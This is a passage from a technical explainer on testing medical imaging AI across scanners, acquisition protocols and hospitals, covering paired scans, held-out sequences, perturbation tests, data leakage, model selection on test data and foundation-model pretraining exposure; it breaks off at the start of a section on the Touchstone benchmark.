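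Pairing is easiest in pathology, where a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on many scanners. Repeated CT would expose a patient to more radiation, which is why Amirian and colleagues used a phantom. MRI doesn't use this kind of radiation, so volunteers can travel between scanners. *Automatic segmentation of the thalamus* tested software that outlines a structure deep in the brain, using scans of one healthy man who had visited 123 MRI scanners in about two and a half years. His 477 images are a good test of whether the outline changes with the scanner, but they can't show how well the software handles disease.

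*Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance* (Swiderska-Chadaj, de Bel and colleagues, 2020) examined how much of a model's drop in performance at other centres came from the scanner. The team trained a network to detect prostate cancer on 582 slides, all digitised on one Philips scanner. Its AUROC was 0.98 in cross-validation, but 0.92 and 0.83 on slides from two outside sources. They then rescanned the outside slides on the Philips scanner and ran the same network again.

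The weaker result rose from 0.83 to 0.88, while the other went from 0.92 to 0.91. Switching scanners therefore recovered about a third of the 0.15 that the model had lost at the weaker source. The remaining 0.10 must have other causes, such as staining, tissue preparation or the patients. These estimates are rough, since the two test sets had only 85 and 50 slides.

A further experiment suggested that the slides' appearance affected performance. Swiderska-Chadaj and colleagues used a neural network to give the original outside images the colour and sharpness of the training images. AUROC rose to 0.98 and 0.97, higher than with rescanning. Rescanning can't correct staining differences because the stain is already on the glass, but software can alter the effects of both the stain and the scanner.

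### Five slide scanners in SCORPION

*SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to five scanners, two from Leica (the AT2 and GT450) and one each from Roche, 3DHistech and Philips. The team digitised 48 slides on every scanner, aligned the images and cut ten matching regions from each slide, which gave 480 pieces of tissue with five images of each.

Earlier pathology benchmarks such as Camelyon17 and MIDOG 2021, a challenge in detecting dividing cells, don't have matched images of this kind, so they can measure a model's accuracy on an unfamiliar scanner but not whether it would have given the same patient the same answer on another scanner.

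Matching also makes differences between scanners easier to see. When Ryu and colleagues plotted the colours of all the images together, the five scanners overlapped heavily because the tissue varied so much from one region to the next. Comparing each image with the AT2 image of the same tissue separated most of the scanners clearly, but the colours of the GT450, Leica's other scanner, stayed close to the AT2's. Training on the AT2 and holding out the GT450 would therefore be a fairly easy test, at least in terms of colour.

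To measure agreement, Ryu and colleagues ran a model that outlines cancer and the surrounding tissue on all five images of each region. For each of the ten pairs of scanners, they calculated the Dice score between the model's outlines on one scanner and its outlines on the other. They report the average and the lowest score.

The basic model averaged 84.9 out of 100, with a minimum of 75.6. Because each scanner appears in four of the ten pairs, one unusual scanner could cause a gap this large between the average and the minimum. If its four pairs each scored 74 and the other six scored 92, the average would be 84.8, which might look acceptable. From the minimum of 74, a reader could tell that hospitals using that scanner could get rather different outlines. The model's training slides came from only two scanners, the AT2 and the 3DHistech, so nine of the ten pairs involved at least one unfamiliar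 scanner.

Ryu and colleagues also tried their own training method, which penalises a model for treating an image and its recoloured copy differently. The version with the best agreement raised the average to 90.3 and the minimum to 85.4.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A model that labelled every pixel as background would give identical results on all five scanners but miss every cancer. Ryu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they increased the penalty for inconsistency. Agreement between scanners kept improving, but beyond a certain penalty weight the outlines became less accurate. They attribute this to the model producing trivial outputs that were easy to repeat.

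The version with the best agreement also improved the Dice score against the reference outlines, from 80.0 to 82.1, on a separate set of labelled slides. All of those slides came from the two training scanners, so the experiment shows that the model became more consistent on the three unfamiliar scanners but doesn't show how accurate it was on them.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether a patient's answer depends on the scanner. Suppose two scanners each scan the same 100 slides, one per patient, and a model gives the correct yes-or-no answer for 90 of them on each scanner. If it makes the same ten mistakes on both, every patient gets the same answer from either scanner, but if none of the mistakes overlap, 20 patients get different answers. A paired test with reference labels can distinguish these cases by counting how many answers change between scanners and how many of those change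 from right to wrong.

Agreement between a model's internal features is an even less direct measure. In *Impact of CT dose on AI performance*, Martín Asiain, Amirian and colleagues (2026) used the Swiss phantom again and found that SwinUNETR's features were the most stable of four sets when the radiation dose changed. On CT scans of real patients, however, SwinUNETR was the least accurate of the four at recognising organs (81.8%). The foundation model CT-FM was the most accurate (96.5%), even though its features seemed to retain information about both the dose and the manufacturer.

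Small disagreements matter most when a score decides a patient's treatment. At a European radiology congress in 2026, the radiologist Merel Huisman said that up to 7% of patients move to a different risk category depending on the scanner vendor, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The article doesn't name the study behind this figure, but the figure closely matches a result in *Coronary Artery Calcification Scoring with State-of-the-Art CT Scanners from Different Vendors* (Willemink, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2014).

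Calcium scoring estimates the risk of heart disease from calcium in the coronary arteries. Willemink and colleagues placed 15 donated human hearts in a chest phantom and scanned each on CT systems from four manufacturers at equal radiation doses. The median score ranged from 332 on one make to 469 on another. They then used these differences to simulate scanning 432 people at intermediate risk on another make. Between 0.5% and 6.5% of them changed risk category, depending on the pair of makes.

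AuntMinnie's *CT scanners show better agreement on risk than on CAC scores* (2014) reports this as between two and 28 of the 432 people, with the most changes between Siemens and GE. Each manufacturer's own software calculated the scores, so the differences could come from the software as well as the scanner. The figure also comes from a simulation based on 15 hearts and conventional scoring software, so it doesn't measure how often an AI model's output changes.

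The team also could not say which make of scanner gave the correct scores, because they had to preserve the hearts for teaching and so could not measure how much calcium each contained. van der Werf, Dobrolinska and colleagues (2023), in *Vendor Independent Coronary Calcium Scoring Improves Individual Risk Assessment*, later developed a calibration tool that puts scores from different makes on a common scale, and assessed it using data from a large American study of heart disease.

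## Splitting by acquisition protocol

Two hospitals with the same scanner can produce different images because their staff may choose different settings. A hospital can also change its settings overnight without buying any equipment. Developers test whether a model still works after such a change by running it on scans made under a protocol they left out of the training data.

### Settings that change the image

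An MRI *sequence* is the timed pattern of radio pulses and measurements that makes the image. It determines which tissues look bright. Fluid, for example, is bright on a T2-weighted scan and dark on a T1-weighted one. Field strength, measured in tesla (T), also affects the image. According to *A Comparative Study of Consistency on 1.5-T to 3.0-T Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, 3 T scanners have a higher signal-to-noise ratio than 1.5 T scanners and generally produce sharper images.

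In CT, a lower dose adds noise, a sharper kernel brings out edges but amplifies noise, and thicker slices blur small structures. The *contrast phase* is the delay between injecting contrast dye and scanning. Some liver tumours stand out half a minute after the injection and then fade into the surrounding tissue.

A chest X-ray taken from front to back, the usual view on a portable unit, makes the heart look larger than one taken from back to front. In pathology, the standard stain colours nuclei blue and most other tissue pink, while other stains mark a single protein. A thicker tissue section looks darker and has more overlapping cells.

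Some settings are much easier than others to vary while keeping the patient the same.

| Setting | How to vary it for the same patient |
|---|---|
| MRI sequence | Use the several sequences that most MRI examinations already include |
| MRI field strength | Scan the patient again on another machine |
| CT kernel and slice thickness | Process the same raw data again |
| CT dose | Add simulated noise to the raw data |
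| CT contrast phase | Use examinations that include several phases |
| X-ray view, portable or fixed unit | Find patients who had both kinds of X-ray a short time apart |
| Stain and section thickness | Cut and stain neighbouring sections from the same tissue block |

### From settings to groups

Sequences, views or stains with different names can be closely related. *MosaicMRI* (2026) trained networks to reconstruct images of joints, bones and muscles from raw MRI data, each using one group of sequences, and tested each network on every group. Networks trained on fat-suppressed scans, which remove the signal from fat, usually did better on other fat-suppressed scans than on the rest. Holding out all fat-suppressed sequences is therefore a harder test than holding out one while training on another.

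Splitting by a continuous setting requires cut points. Hospitals work from presets, so the values usually form clumps, and the cuts should fall in the gaps between them. *Retrospective macromolecular pool fraction mapping from conventional clinical MRI* (van Lune, Fuderer and colleagues, 2026) uses T1-weighted brain scans whose repetition times fall into three clumps: 5.0 to 5.4 milliseconds, 1,780 to 2,080, and 2,500. A cut at 2,000 would split the middle clump and put nearly identical scans on both sides, so the result would differ little from an in-distribution test.

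Scans on either side of a gap can also differ in more than the setting. In this collection, every scan in the middle clump came from a Siemens scanner in Istanbul, and every scan at 2,500 milliseconds came from a Philips scanner in Utrecht. A split between those two clumps would be labelled a test of repetition time but would also test a new hospital and a new scanner make. The shortest times belong to a different sequence, also used in Utrecht on Philips scanners, so splitting them off does test a change of protocol.

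Developers should choose the cut points before they see any results, and check that each group has enough patients with and without the disease. They also need to keep all versions of a patient's scan on the same side of the split, since hospitals often store the same CT scan at both 1 mm and 5 mm slice thickness.

### Slice thickness from 1 to 5 mm

Suppose the developers of a lung nodule model have CT scans with slice thicknesses of 1, 2.5 and 5 mm. They can hold out any one of these thicknesses for testing, but the results will support a different claim in each case.

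| Trained on | Tested on | Type of test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 mm | 2.5 mm | Interpolation | The model works at a thickness between those in training |
| 1 and 2.5 mm | 5 mm | Extrapolation | The model works on thicker slices than those in training |
| 2.5 and 5 mm | 1 mm | Extrapolation | The model works on thinner slices than those in training |

Extrapolating to 5 mm is likely to be the hardest because of the *partial volume effect*. Each slice averages the tissue within its thickness, so a nodule that only partly fills a slice looks fainter. A nodule 4 mm across completely fills at least one 1 mm slice, so its centre appears at full contrast. Depending on where the slices fall, the centre appears at 80% to 100% of full contrast with 2.5 mm slices and at 40% to 80% with 5 mm slices. The best case at 5 mm is no better than the worst case at 2.5 mm, so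 a model that did well at 2.5 mm could still miss many nodules at 5 mm.

A small simulation in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) fits this pattern. Soliman ran a public nodule detector on 21 scans and imitated thicker slices by averaging neighbouring ones. The detector found 45.2% of 126 nodules on the original scans, 41.3% at a nominal 3 mm (the actual spacing was 2.5 mm) and 26.2% at 5 mm. Its training set, LUNA16, has no slices thicker than 2.5 mm, so only the 5 mm test clearly required extrapolation. The absolute figures are less reliable. LUNA16 and the 21 test scans both come from LIDC-IDRI, so the detector may have trained on some of the same patients. A sensitivity of 45% would then be surprisingly low, and may point to a fault in the set-up.

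Models can also have trouble with slices thinner than those they were trained on, even though thinner slices contain more detail. In *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system*, Higashibori, Fukumoto and colleagues (2025) processed the scans of 63 patients at three slice thicknesses and ran a commercial detector on each version. The detector's training data had no 0.25 mm slices.

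| Slice thickness | Sensitivity | False alarms per scan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 79.8% | 2.8 |
| 1 mm | 91.5% | 5.2 |
| 0.25 mm | 86.7% | 4.7 |

The thinnest slices were noisier, and the noise hid some faint nodules. However, the difference in sensitivity between 1 mm and 0.25 mm slices was not statistically significant. The radiologists had also set the reference answers mainly on 1 mm slices, which may have favoured that thickness. The detector missed about one nodule in five at 5 mm, the slice thickness the manufacturer recommends.

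Developers can test a model at magnetic field strengths both above and below those used in training. *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments* (2025) tested a model that reconstructs heart MRI from incomplete data at 0.55 T, which is below the strengths in routine use, and 5 T, which is above them. Neither strength was in the training data, and the model outperformed the other methods at both. To measure how much a model's performance drops at new strengths, though, developers need to compare it with the same model's performance at familiar ones.

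### When the patient determines the protocol

Staff often choose a protocol based on the patient's condition, as with the portable X-rays at Mount Sinai. If developers train on X-rays from fixed units and test on portable ones, the test set differs in both the view and the patients, who are sicker and more likely to have tubes and wires across the chest.

The same problem affects other acquisition settings. *Advancing 1.5T MR imaging* notes that 3 T scanners are unsuitable for some patients, including pregnant women and people with metal implants. Doctors may avoid contrast dye in patients with poor kidney function. Many CT scanners automatically raise the dose for larger patients, so a low-dose group may contain slimmer patients.

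Patients who had both protocols can help separate the effect of the protocol from that of the patient mix. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonias on fixed units and 80% on portable ones. Among patients who had both kinds of X-ray within a day, it detects 84% on fixed units and 82% on portable ones. The protocol seems to account for about two of the ten percentage points, and the patient mix for most of the rest. This is only an estimate, because patients who have both kinds of X-ray are unusual, and pneumonia can change within a day.

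### Factorial tests

CT allows a cleaner test because software can reconstruct many images from one set of raw data. In a *factorial design*, researchers choose several settings and produce an image for every combination of their values. Comparing two images that differ in only one setting isolates that setting's effect, and comparing all the combinations shows whether the effect depends on the other settings.

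Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) filled in part of such a grid in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*. They ran a commercial system on four versions of the same 300 lung screening scans, all from one Siemens scanner. The task was to identify scans containing a nodule with a solid part large enough to affect the patient's follow-up. The table gives the system's sensitivity.

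| Kernel | 1 mm slices | 2 mm slices |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Not tested | 74.8% |
| Medium-soft | 77.5% | 74.8% |
| Sharp | 31.5% | Not tested |

Changing the thickness with the medium-soft kernel made no significant difference. Changing to the sharp kernel at 1 mm cut sensitivity by more than half, although the system still found 82.0% of the important nodules, against 87.4% with the medium-soft kernel. The drop came from the next step, in which the system classifies each nodule by type. Among nodules that could be matched, its classification agreed with the radiologists' for 50 of 57 with the medium-soft kernel, but only 11 of 62 with the sharp one. Such errors lower sensitivity because a nodule wrongly labelled as calcified, for instance, no longer counts as important.

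Because the two cells are empty, the experiment can't show whether the sharp kernel does less harm at 2 mm. It might, since thicker slices average out some noise.

Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, compared nine versions of each of 100 chest CT scans, covering every combination of three doses and three reconstruction kernels. They simulated the lower doses by adding noise to the raw data. They measured how well numerical features of the lungs agreed across the nine versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Measures of brightness averaged 0.97 and measures of texture only 0.50, so a model that relies on texture could lose more accuracy when the protocol changes.

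A factorial design may lack some combinations because the equipment doesn't support them. Amirian and colleagues scanned their phantom at five doses, from 1 to 14 mGy, and reconstructed the images with several algorithms. One GE scanner offered deep-learning reconstruction only at the three lowest doses, and only one other GE scanner offered it at the two highest. Pooling all the deep-learning images to study dose would therefore confound dose with scanner.

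### Holding out an MRI sequence

In MRI, a new sequence can matter more than a new hospital. Van Lune and colleagues built a network that estimates the share of a tissue's protons bound to large molecules, which falls when nerve fibres lose their insulating myelin. They trained one version only on Philips scans from Utrecht made with the spoiled gradient echo sequence, then tested it on that sequence and on another, MPRAGE.

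| Test scans | What is new | Average estimate in white matter |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled gradient echo, Philips, Utrecht | Patients only | 0.177 |
| MPRAGE, Philips, Utrecht | Patients and sequence | 0.146 |
| MPRAGE, Siemens, Istanbul | Patients, sequence, make and hospital | 0.148 |

Almost all of the shift appeared when the sequence changed, and the new scanner make and hospital added no visible shift. When the team trained on MPRAGE and held out spoiled gradient echo instead, the estimate was 0.126 on the unseen sequence, compared with about 0.18 on MPRAGE. A version trained on both sequences gave estimates between 0.177 and 0.186 in all three groups. None of the patients had a reference measurement, so these figures show how consistent the estimates were but not how accurate.

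*Impact of MRI sequence heterogeneity on deep learning–based segmentation of brain metastases* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared types of T1-weighted scan within one Korean hospital. A network trained only on one type, T1 SPACE 3D, had a Dice score of 46 out of 100 on another type, MPR Range. The same network trained on all types scored 80.

That contrast exaggerates the effect of the protocol. The first network was trained on only 156 T1 SPACE 3D scans and scored 62 on that type. The second was trained on 889 MPR Range scans and still scored higher on T1 SPACE 3D, with 68. When each network was tested on the other type, the first network's score fell by 16 points and the second's by 7, an average of about 11. This average is a rough estimate because the test set had only 12 scans of each type.

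### The fruit experiment

Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, scanned fruit and vegetables instead of patients. They imaged 16 pieces (four each of kiwi, lime, apple and onion) with five MRI sequences and measured 107 radiomics features of each piece. They then used a classifier based on decision trees to identify the type. Earlier work had found that eight of the features were stable across all five sequences.

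With those eight features, F1 averaged 0.98 when training and test scans came from the same sequence. A classifier trained on T2 maps and tested on a fast sequence called T2-HASTE still scored about 0.86. With all 107 features, the score on the unseen sequence fell to 0.29, little better than guessing among four types. The eight-feature classifiers' average performance loss on unfamiliar data fell from 31% with one training sequence to 22% with two, 15% with three and 11% with four.

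The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is uncertain. The paper says in one place that the 107-feature classifiers retained about 30% of their performance and in another that they retained 52%, while its abstract reports a 40% loss. It also reports an 8% loss on "unseen protocols" after training on all five sequences, which left none unseen. Even with the eight stable features, classifiers trained on T2-HASTE scored only 0.30 to 0.41 when both the sequence and the way of outlining the fruit changed.

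The test also favoured the eight features. Researchers had selected them using all five sequences, including those later held out, and the same 16 pieces appeared in training and testing. Most of the eight describe shape or overall brightness. Shape hardly depends on the sequence and helps to tell a lime from an apple, but it may be little help in judging whether a tumour is malignant.

### Perturbing the images

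Developers who have no scans from another protocol can alter the ones they have. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) altered pathology images in 11 ways, including noise, compression, blur, rotation and stain changes. They tested 12 foundation models and two older networks on four datasets.

For each kind of alteration, they set a maximum strength, and software searched within that limit for the version of the image that most increased the model's error. They then raised the limit in steps and measured AUROC at each one. The *perturbation performance index* (PPI) is the area under the resulting curve:

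PPI = ∫₀¹ AUROC(τ) dτ ≈ (1/L) Σ AUROC(τₗ)

Here τ is the strength of the alteration, rescaled so that 0 is the weakest tested and 1 the strongest, and L is the number of evenly spaced strengths. If a model's AUROC at five strengths is 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45, its PPI is their average, 0.74. A model that scored 0.74 at every strength would have the same PPI, so the curve is worth publishing along with the index.

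Noise, brightness and compression did the most damage, with PPIs of about 0.4 to 0.6. Changes of stain and colour gave about 0.6 to 0.75, and blur, rotation, cropping and zoom about 0.8 to 1.0. These rankings depend on the range of strengths used for each alteration. For example, a wider range of rotations would lower the PPI for rotation. Comparing models on the same alterations is more reliable. In these comparisons, foundation models generally beat the older networks, but the benefit of larger models levelled off at roughly 300 to 600 million parameters.

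### Splitting by clusters when metadata are missing

*Extending TotalSegmentator* (2026) recovers some CT and MRI settings from the image itself, much as other networks do for X-ray views, though it warns that its kernel codes and noise scores have no universal clinical units. Another option is to group images that look alike to a network and hold out one group at a time. Yajnik and colleagues call their version *Non-Redundant K-fold* validation. It has four steps:

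1. Run every image through a pretrained network, which turns it into a list of numbers.
2. Within each class, such as tumour and normal, sort the images into five clusters with similar numbers.
3. Assign whole clusters to five folds, then train a simple classifier on four folds and test it on the fifth, repeating for every fold.
4. Subtract the average AUROC of ordinary random cross-validation from the average AUROC of these five tests.

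The mean change ranged from −0.02 on NCT, a collection of colorectal tissue, to −0.23 on PanNuke, which covers many tissue types. PanNuke's folds share patients and slides, which probably inflated its random cross-validation score, so part of the 0.23 drop may reflect that overlap. The most robust foundation models lost about 0.07 on average, while some older or smaller models lost up to 0.36.

A cluster may correspond to a scanner or stain, but it may equally correspond to a tissue type or disease stage. If even a few hundred images have usable metadata, developers can check this by counting how many from each site or protocol fall in each cluster. Clustering small patches can also split one patient's data across several folds, so developers should group the data by patient first.

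### What the substitutes cannot show

Altered images and clusters both reuse patients and labels from hospitals whose data the developers already have. Changing the stain on a slide from Hospital A does not affect that hospital's mix of patients, its disease rate or its pathologists' judgements, any of which may differ at Hospital C.

Alterations also cover only the changes that someone thought to program. Soliman acknowledges that adding noise to a finished CT image does not reproduce a real dose reduction, which also changes the noise texture in ways that depend on the scanner and kernel. Clustering can only regroup the images already in a collection, so if no hospital in the collection uses a particular stain, no fold will test for it.

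Neither figure predicts the AUROC at a new hospital. A search for the most damaging alteration may find one that harms performance more than any real scanner would, while a new laboratory may change the tissue preparation, stain and scanner all at once. Yajnik and colleagues describe their folds as an approximation to deployment at other sites, but they did not compare them with a split by hospital. One of their datasets, PANDA, comes from more than one centre, so it could be used for that comparison.

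## Keeping the held-out data unseen

A split by hospital, scanner or protocol gives a fair test only if nothing from the held-out data influenced the model beforehand. Held-out images can enter the training set when a patient has visited two hospitals or someone has copied a file. Even images that stay out of the training set can influence the developers' decisions, such as which version of the model to keep.

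### Shared patients and copied images

A patient scanned at Hospital A and then referred to Hospital C may be in both the training and test data, usually under a different code at each hospital. The most reliable check is to compare names or national patient numbers before de-identification. Hospitals that can't share these can scramble them with the same secret key and compare the results. It is better to remove shared patients from the training set than from the test set, because referred patients may be sicker than the rest and removing them from the test set would change what the test measures.

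People who work with public datasets often can't make this check. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) audited models that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, and couldn't link patients across their four datasets. They could still look for copied images, which are a danger with public data. The download for one of the datasets, TBX11K, includes copies of two others, Montgomery and Shenzhen. A developer who trained on everything in the download and then ran an "external" test on Shenzhen would be testing on images from the training set.

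Akhtar and colleagues excluded the bundled copies and searched the remaining 9,200 images for duplicates using two kinds of hash. A file hash is a short code computed from a file's exact contents, so it finds identical files but misses resized or re-saved copies. A perceptual hash can match such copies because it records only an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. The software shrinks each image to 32 by 32 pixels and summarises this pattern as 64 yes-or-no values. Two images that differ in at most four values count as possible duplicates. The search found no identical files but 249 possible duplicate pairs, involving 313 images. Nobody inspected the pairs, and some may show different patients, since chest X-rays look much alike at that size.

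### Preprocessing and thresholds

Developers usually normalise images before training, for example by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. If they compute these values from all their hospitals, the test hospital has influenced the model's input. Harmonisation, which adjusts images or features to make sites look alike, can leak more information because some methods estimate a separate correction for every site. Developers can prevent these leaks by computing everything on the training hospitals and applying it unchanged to the test hospital. To check, they can delete the test hospital's files and prepare the training data again, which should produce identical output.

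A product may be designed to adjust itself to each new hospital using that hospital's unlabelled images. It can legitimately be tested that way, but the claim must include the adjustment, and the test needs a realistic mix of patients. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tried this in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* with models that classify white blood cells. Rescaling the features with the new laboratory's averages helped when the cell types were evenly balanced, but when neutrophils dominated, as they do in ordinary blood, the same rescaling lowered macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over cell types) by 0.07 to 0.08.

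Choosing a decision threshold on the test data also leaks information. Akhtar and colleagues chose a threshold for each of four models to reach 95% sensitivity on TBX11K's training images, then applied it unchanged to four test sets. Only four of the 16 results reached 95%. Most of the others missed by a few points, and none fell below 85%. But two of the four that reached the target had a specificity under 5%, so the model called almost everyone positive. Developers who picked the threshold on each test set could have reported 95% sensitivity all 16 times. Developers should therefore record the threshold before the test. They can usefully add a second result with a locally chosen threshold if they label it as such.

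### Choosing a model on the test hospital

Developers may train dozens of versions of a model, with different settings or stopped at different points in training. If they keep the version that does best at the test hospital, its score there is too high, because part of its advantage is luck.

Leaderboards have the same problem, even when the organisers keep the labels secret. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good models, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, and the test set has 100 diseased patients. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average. Real submissions from one team share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller. Organisers can limit it by capping the number of submissions and keeping a second test set for a single final run.

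The best-known study of this problem, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), used ordinary pictures rather than medical images. It introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing training methods meant to improve performance on unfamiliar data. DomainBed had seven datasets, each divided into *domains* such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, which correspond to hospitals in medical imaging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried nine methods with 20 random settings each and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

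They also varied how they chose among the 20 settings. The table shows average accuracy on the unseen domain for ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and the top method. IRM looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Top method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | CORAL, 67.2% |
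| Each training domain, held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | MMD, 64.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | MMD, 69.4% |

IRM scores a point lower than ordinary training in the two fair comparisons, but higher when both are tuned on the test domain. If a paper tuned IRM on the test domain but tuned ordinary training on the training domains, IRM would appear to be 2.2 points better.

Nearly all of this reversal comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. Averaged over the other six datasets, ordinary training beats IRM by 1.8 points, even with model selection on the test domain. The coloured digits are still relevant to medicine, because a colour that predicts the label in only some domains works like a site signature. In the published version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz extended the comparison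 to 14 methods and found that none beat ordinary training by more than a point under equal conditions.

Even with a fixed procedure, researchers can narrow the range of settings beforehand using what they know about the test domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, suggest testing each trained model on several unseen domains, since settings tuned to one may not suit the others. In their experiments, using the same settings for three test domains cut the gain from selecting on test data by 35% to 79%.

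### A nested procedure

Suppose developers have data from six hospitals, A to F, and want to test at F. They can choose every setting without using F's data:

1. Set F's images and labels aside, and write down the settings to compare.
2. For each setting, run leave-one-site-out on hospitals A to E. Compute normalisation and harmonisation afresh in each round, from that round's four training hospitals only.
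3. Pick the setting with the best average over the five hospitals. Use the same five tests to fix the length of training and the operating threshold.
4. Train one model on A to E with those choices.
5. Run it once on F and report the result, whatever it is.

The developers can also repeat all five steps with each of the other hospitals in F's place, which makes this a full nested cross-validation. If they then change the method because of the results, all six hospitals become validation data, and they need a seventh for an unbiased test.

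Step 2 selects models by their performance on unseen hospitals rather than on new patients from familiar ones. In DomainBed the equivalent choice did worse, by 3.2 points for ordinary training, but the coloured digits again account for most of that gap. Without them it is 0.8 points. Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell study gives a reason to prefer unseen hospitals. All 15 models it compared had a macro-F1 between 0.98 and 0.997 on the dataset used to train their classifiers, too close together to guide a choice. The model that scored highest there had a macro-F1 0.151 below the best model's on one new dataset and 0.064 below on another, but was itself the best on a third.

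### When the foundation model has already seen the test set

Foundation models are also pretrained on data that the people testing them usually didn't assemble and often can't inspect. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024) describes a model trained on examples for 35 tasks, drawn from 32 public datasets. A public chest X-ray dataset used to test such a model may contain images it was already trained on, perhaps with their labels.

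Research on ordinary pictures suggests that this can matter a lot. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* retrained the general-purpose model CLIP on web images with particular styles removed. It found that a significant part of CLIP's apparent success on unfamiliar styles came from examples of those styles in its usual training data. Retraining without the suspect data is the most direct check, but few hospitals could afford to pretrain a foundation model.

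#### The tuberculosis audit

Akhtar and colleagues tested four models without training them further. Each model scores an X-ray by comparing it with written descriptions of tuberculosis and of its absence. They also checked each model's documentation for information about its pretraining data. The last column gives the AUROC on VinDr-CXR, a set of 3,000 X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals.

| Model | Pretraining data | Known exposure to the test datasets | AUROC |
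|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | Chest X-rays | VinDr-CXR is a documented source | 0.878 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical images and text, some of it not public | None documented, but not ruled out | 0.829 |
| BioMedCLIP | Figures and captions from scientific papers | Unresolved, since papers can reproduce dataset images | 0.713 |
| OpenCLIP | Images and captions from the web | None documented, but web copies are possible | 0.528 |

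CheXficient's pretraining data came partly from the dataset that contains these 3,000 test images, though the documentation doesn't show whether the images themselves were included. Its first place is therefore not evidence that it works at unseen hospitals. It might have come first anyway, since it also beat MedSigLIP by a similar margin on Shenzhen, where no exposure is documented.

A poor result on familiar data is easier to interpret than a good one, because exposure to the data would normally help. On VinDr-CXR, a dataset its developers had used, CheXficient separated tuberculosis from X-rays with no abnormality with an AUROC of 0.945, but its AUROC was only 0.466 against pneumonia and 0.372 against lung tumours. It tended to give tumours higher tuberculosis scores than tuberculosis itself.

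Akhtar and colleagues also measured whether possible duplicates affected a conventional network trained on TBX11K. An ensemble of five training runs had an AUROC of 0.999 on TBX11K's validation images but 0.629 on both Shenzhen and Montgomery. They then removed all 313 suspect images, retrained the five networks and compared the old and new ensembles on the same remaining images.

| Test set, suspect images removed | Original training data | Suspect images removed from training |
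|---|---|---|
| TBX11K validation | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Shenzhen | 0.633 | 0.733 |
| Montgomery | 0.627 | 0.678 |

The external scores rose after the team removed the duplicates, though they should have fallen if duplicates had been inflating them. The rise may be mostly chance, since two of the five networks got worse on each external dataset. The experiment provides no evidence that copied images inflated this network's scores, and the large gap between TBX11K and the other datasets remained. It can't show whether duplicates inflated the scores of the four foundation models, because the team could not search their pretraining images.

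#### The blood-cell audit

A dataset can also be part of a model's pretraining under another name. The developers of DinoBloom, a foundation model for blood cells, reported using an internal collection called "LabAnonymous". Sharma and Tapadiva identified it as MLL23, a set of 41,906 images from a Munich laboratory that others could download only later. A tester who relied on publication dates would have concluded that DinoBloom could not have been trained on MLL23.

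DinoBloom's developers had used every dataset in the audit except Acevedo. Sharma and Tapadiva had chosen Acevedo to train the simple classifiers on top of each frozen model, so none of their three test datasets was new to DinoBloom. The largest DinoBloom model came first of 15 on Acevedo but tenth on MLL23, despite its exposure to that dataset, with a macro-F1 of 0.552 against 0.704 for the leader, RedDino. When Sharma and Tapadiva reversed the direction and tested on Acevedo, DinoBloom did better than on the datasets it had seen, but Acevedo is also an easier dataset, so the audit can't show how much exposure helped DinoBloom.

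To test whether exposure could help, they took a general model with no blood-cell pretraining and trained it further on labeled images from the Matek dataset. They then trained a new classifier on Acevedo, as before. Macro-F1 rose by 0.281 on Matek and by 0.148 on MLL23, which the model had not seen. About half the gain on Matek was specific to that dataset, and the rest probably came from learning about blood cells in general. Because this training used labels, the result may overstate what a model gains from seeing images alone.

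#### What to claim when exposure is unknown

If the documentation doesn't show whether the pretraining data included the test hospital, the developers can say that the hospital was absent from the data they used to adapt the model and that pretraining exposure is unknown. They shouldn't say that the model was never trained on the hospital's data, because finding no record of exposure doesn't rule it out.

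Comparisons between foundation models are hard to interpret when the models may differ in how much of the held-out data they saw during pretraining. It is safer to compare results from a single model, such as CheXficient's results against healthy lungs and against pneumonia, because both come from the same pretraining.

The strongest evidence comes from scans that a hospital made after the developers finished the model. Older scans from a private archive are the next best option, but the tester should ask whether the hospital has ever supplied images to a company or research group, because private scans can also end up in training data. MedSigLIP's training data, for example, included non-public sources.

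### Keeping the data out of developers' hands

A *sequestered* test set is one that developers can't access. Keeping only the labels secret is not enough. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition in outlining organs and tumours, released its test scans but withheld the reference outlines. *Touchstone Benchmark* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that other researchers later outlined those scans and added them to public training datasets. A model trained on those datasets can't be scored fairly on the competition's leaderboard, because its training data included the test scans.

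#### Touchstone

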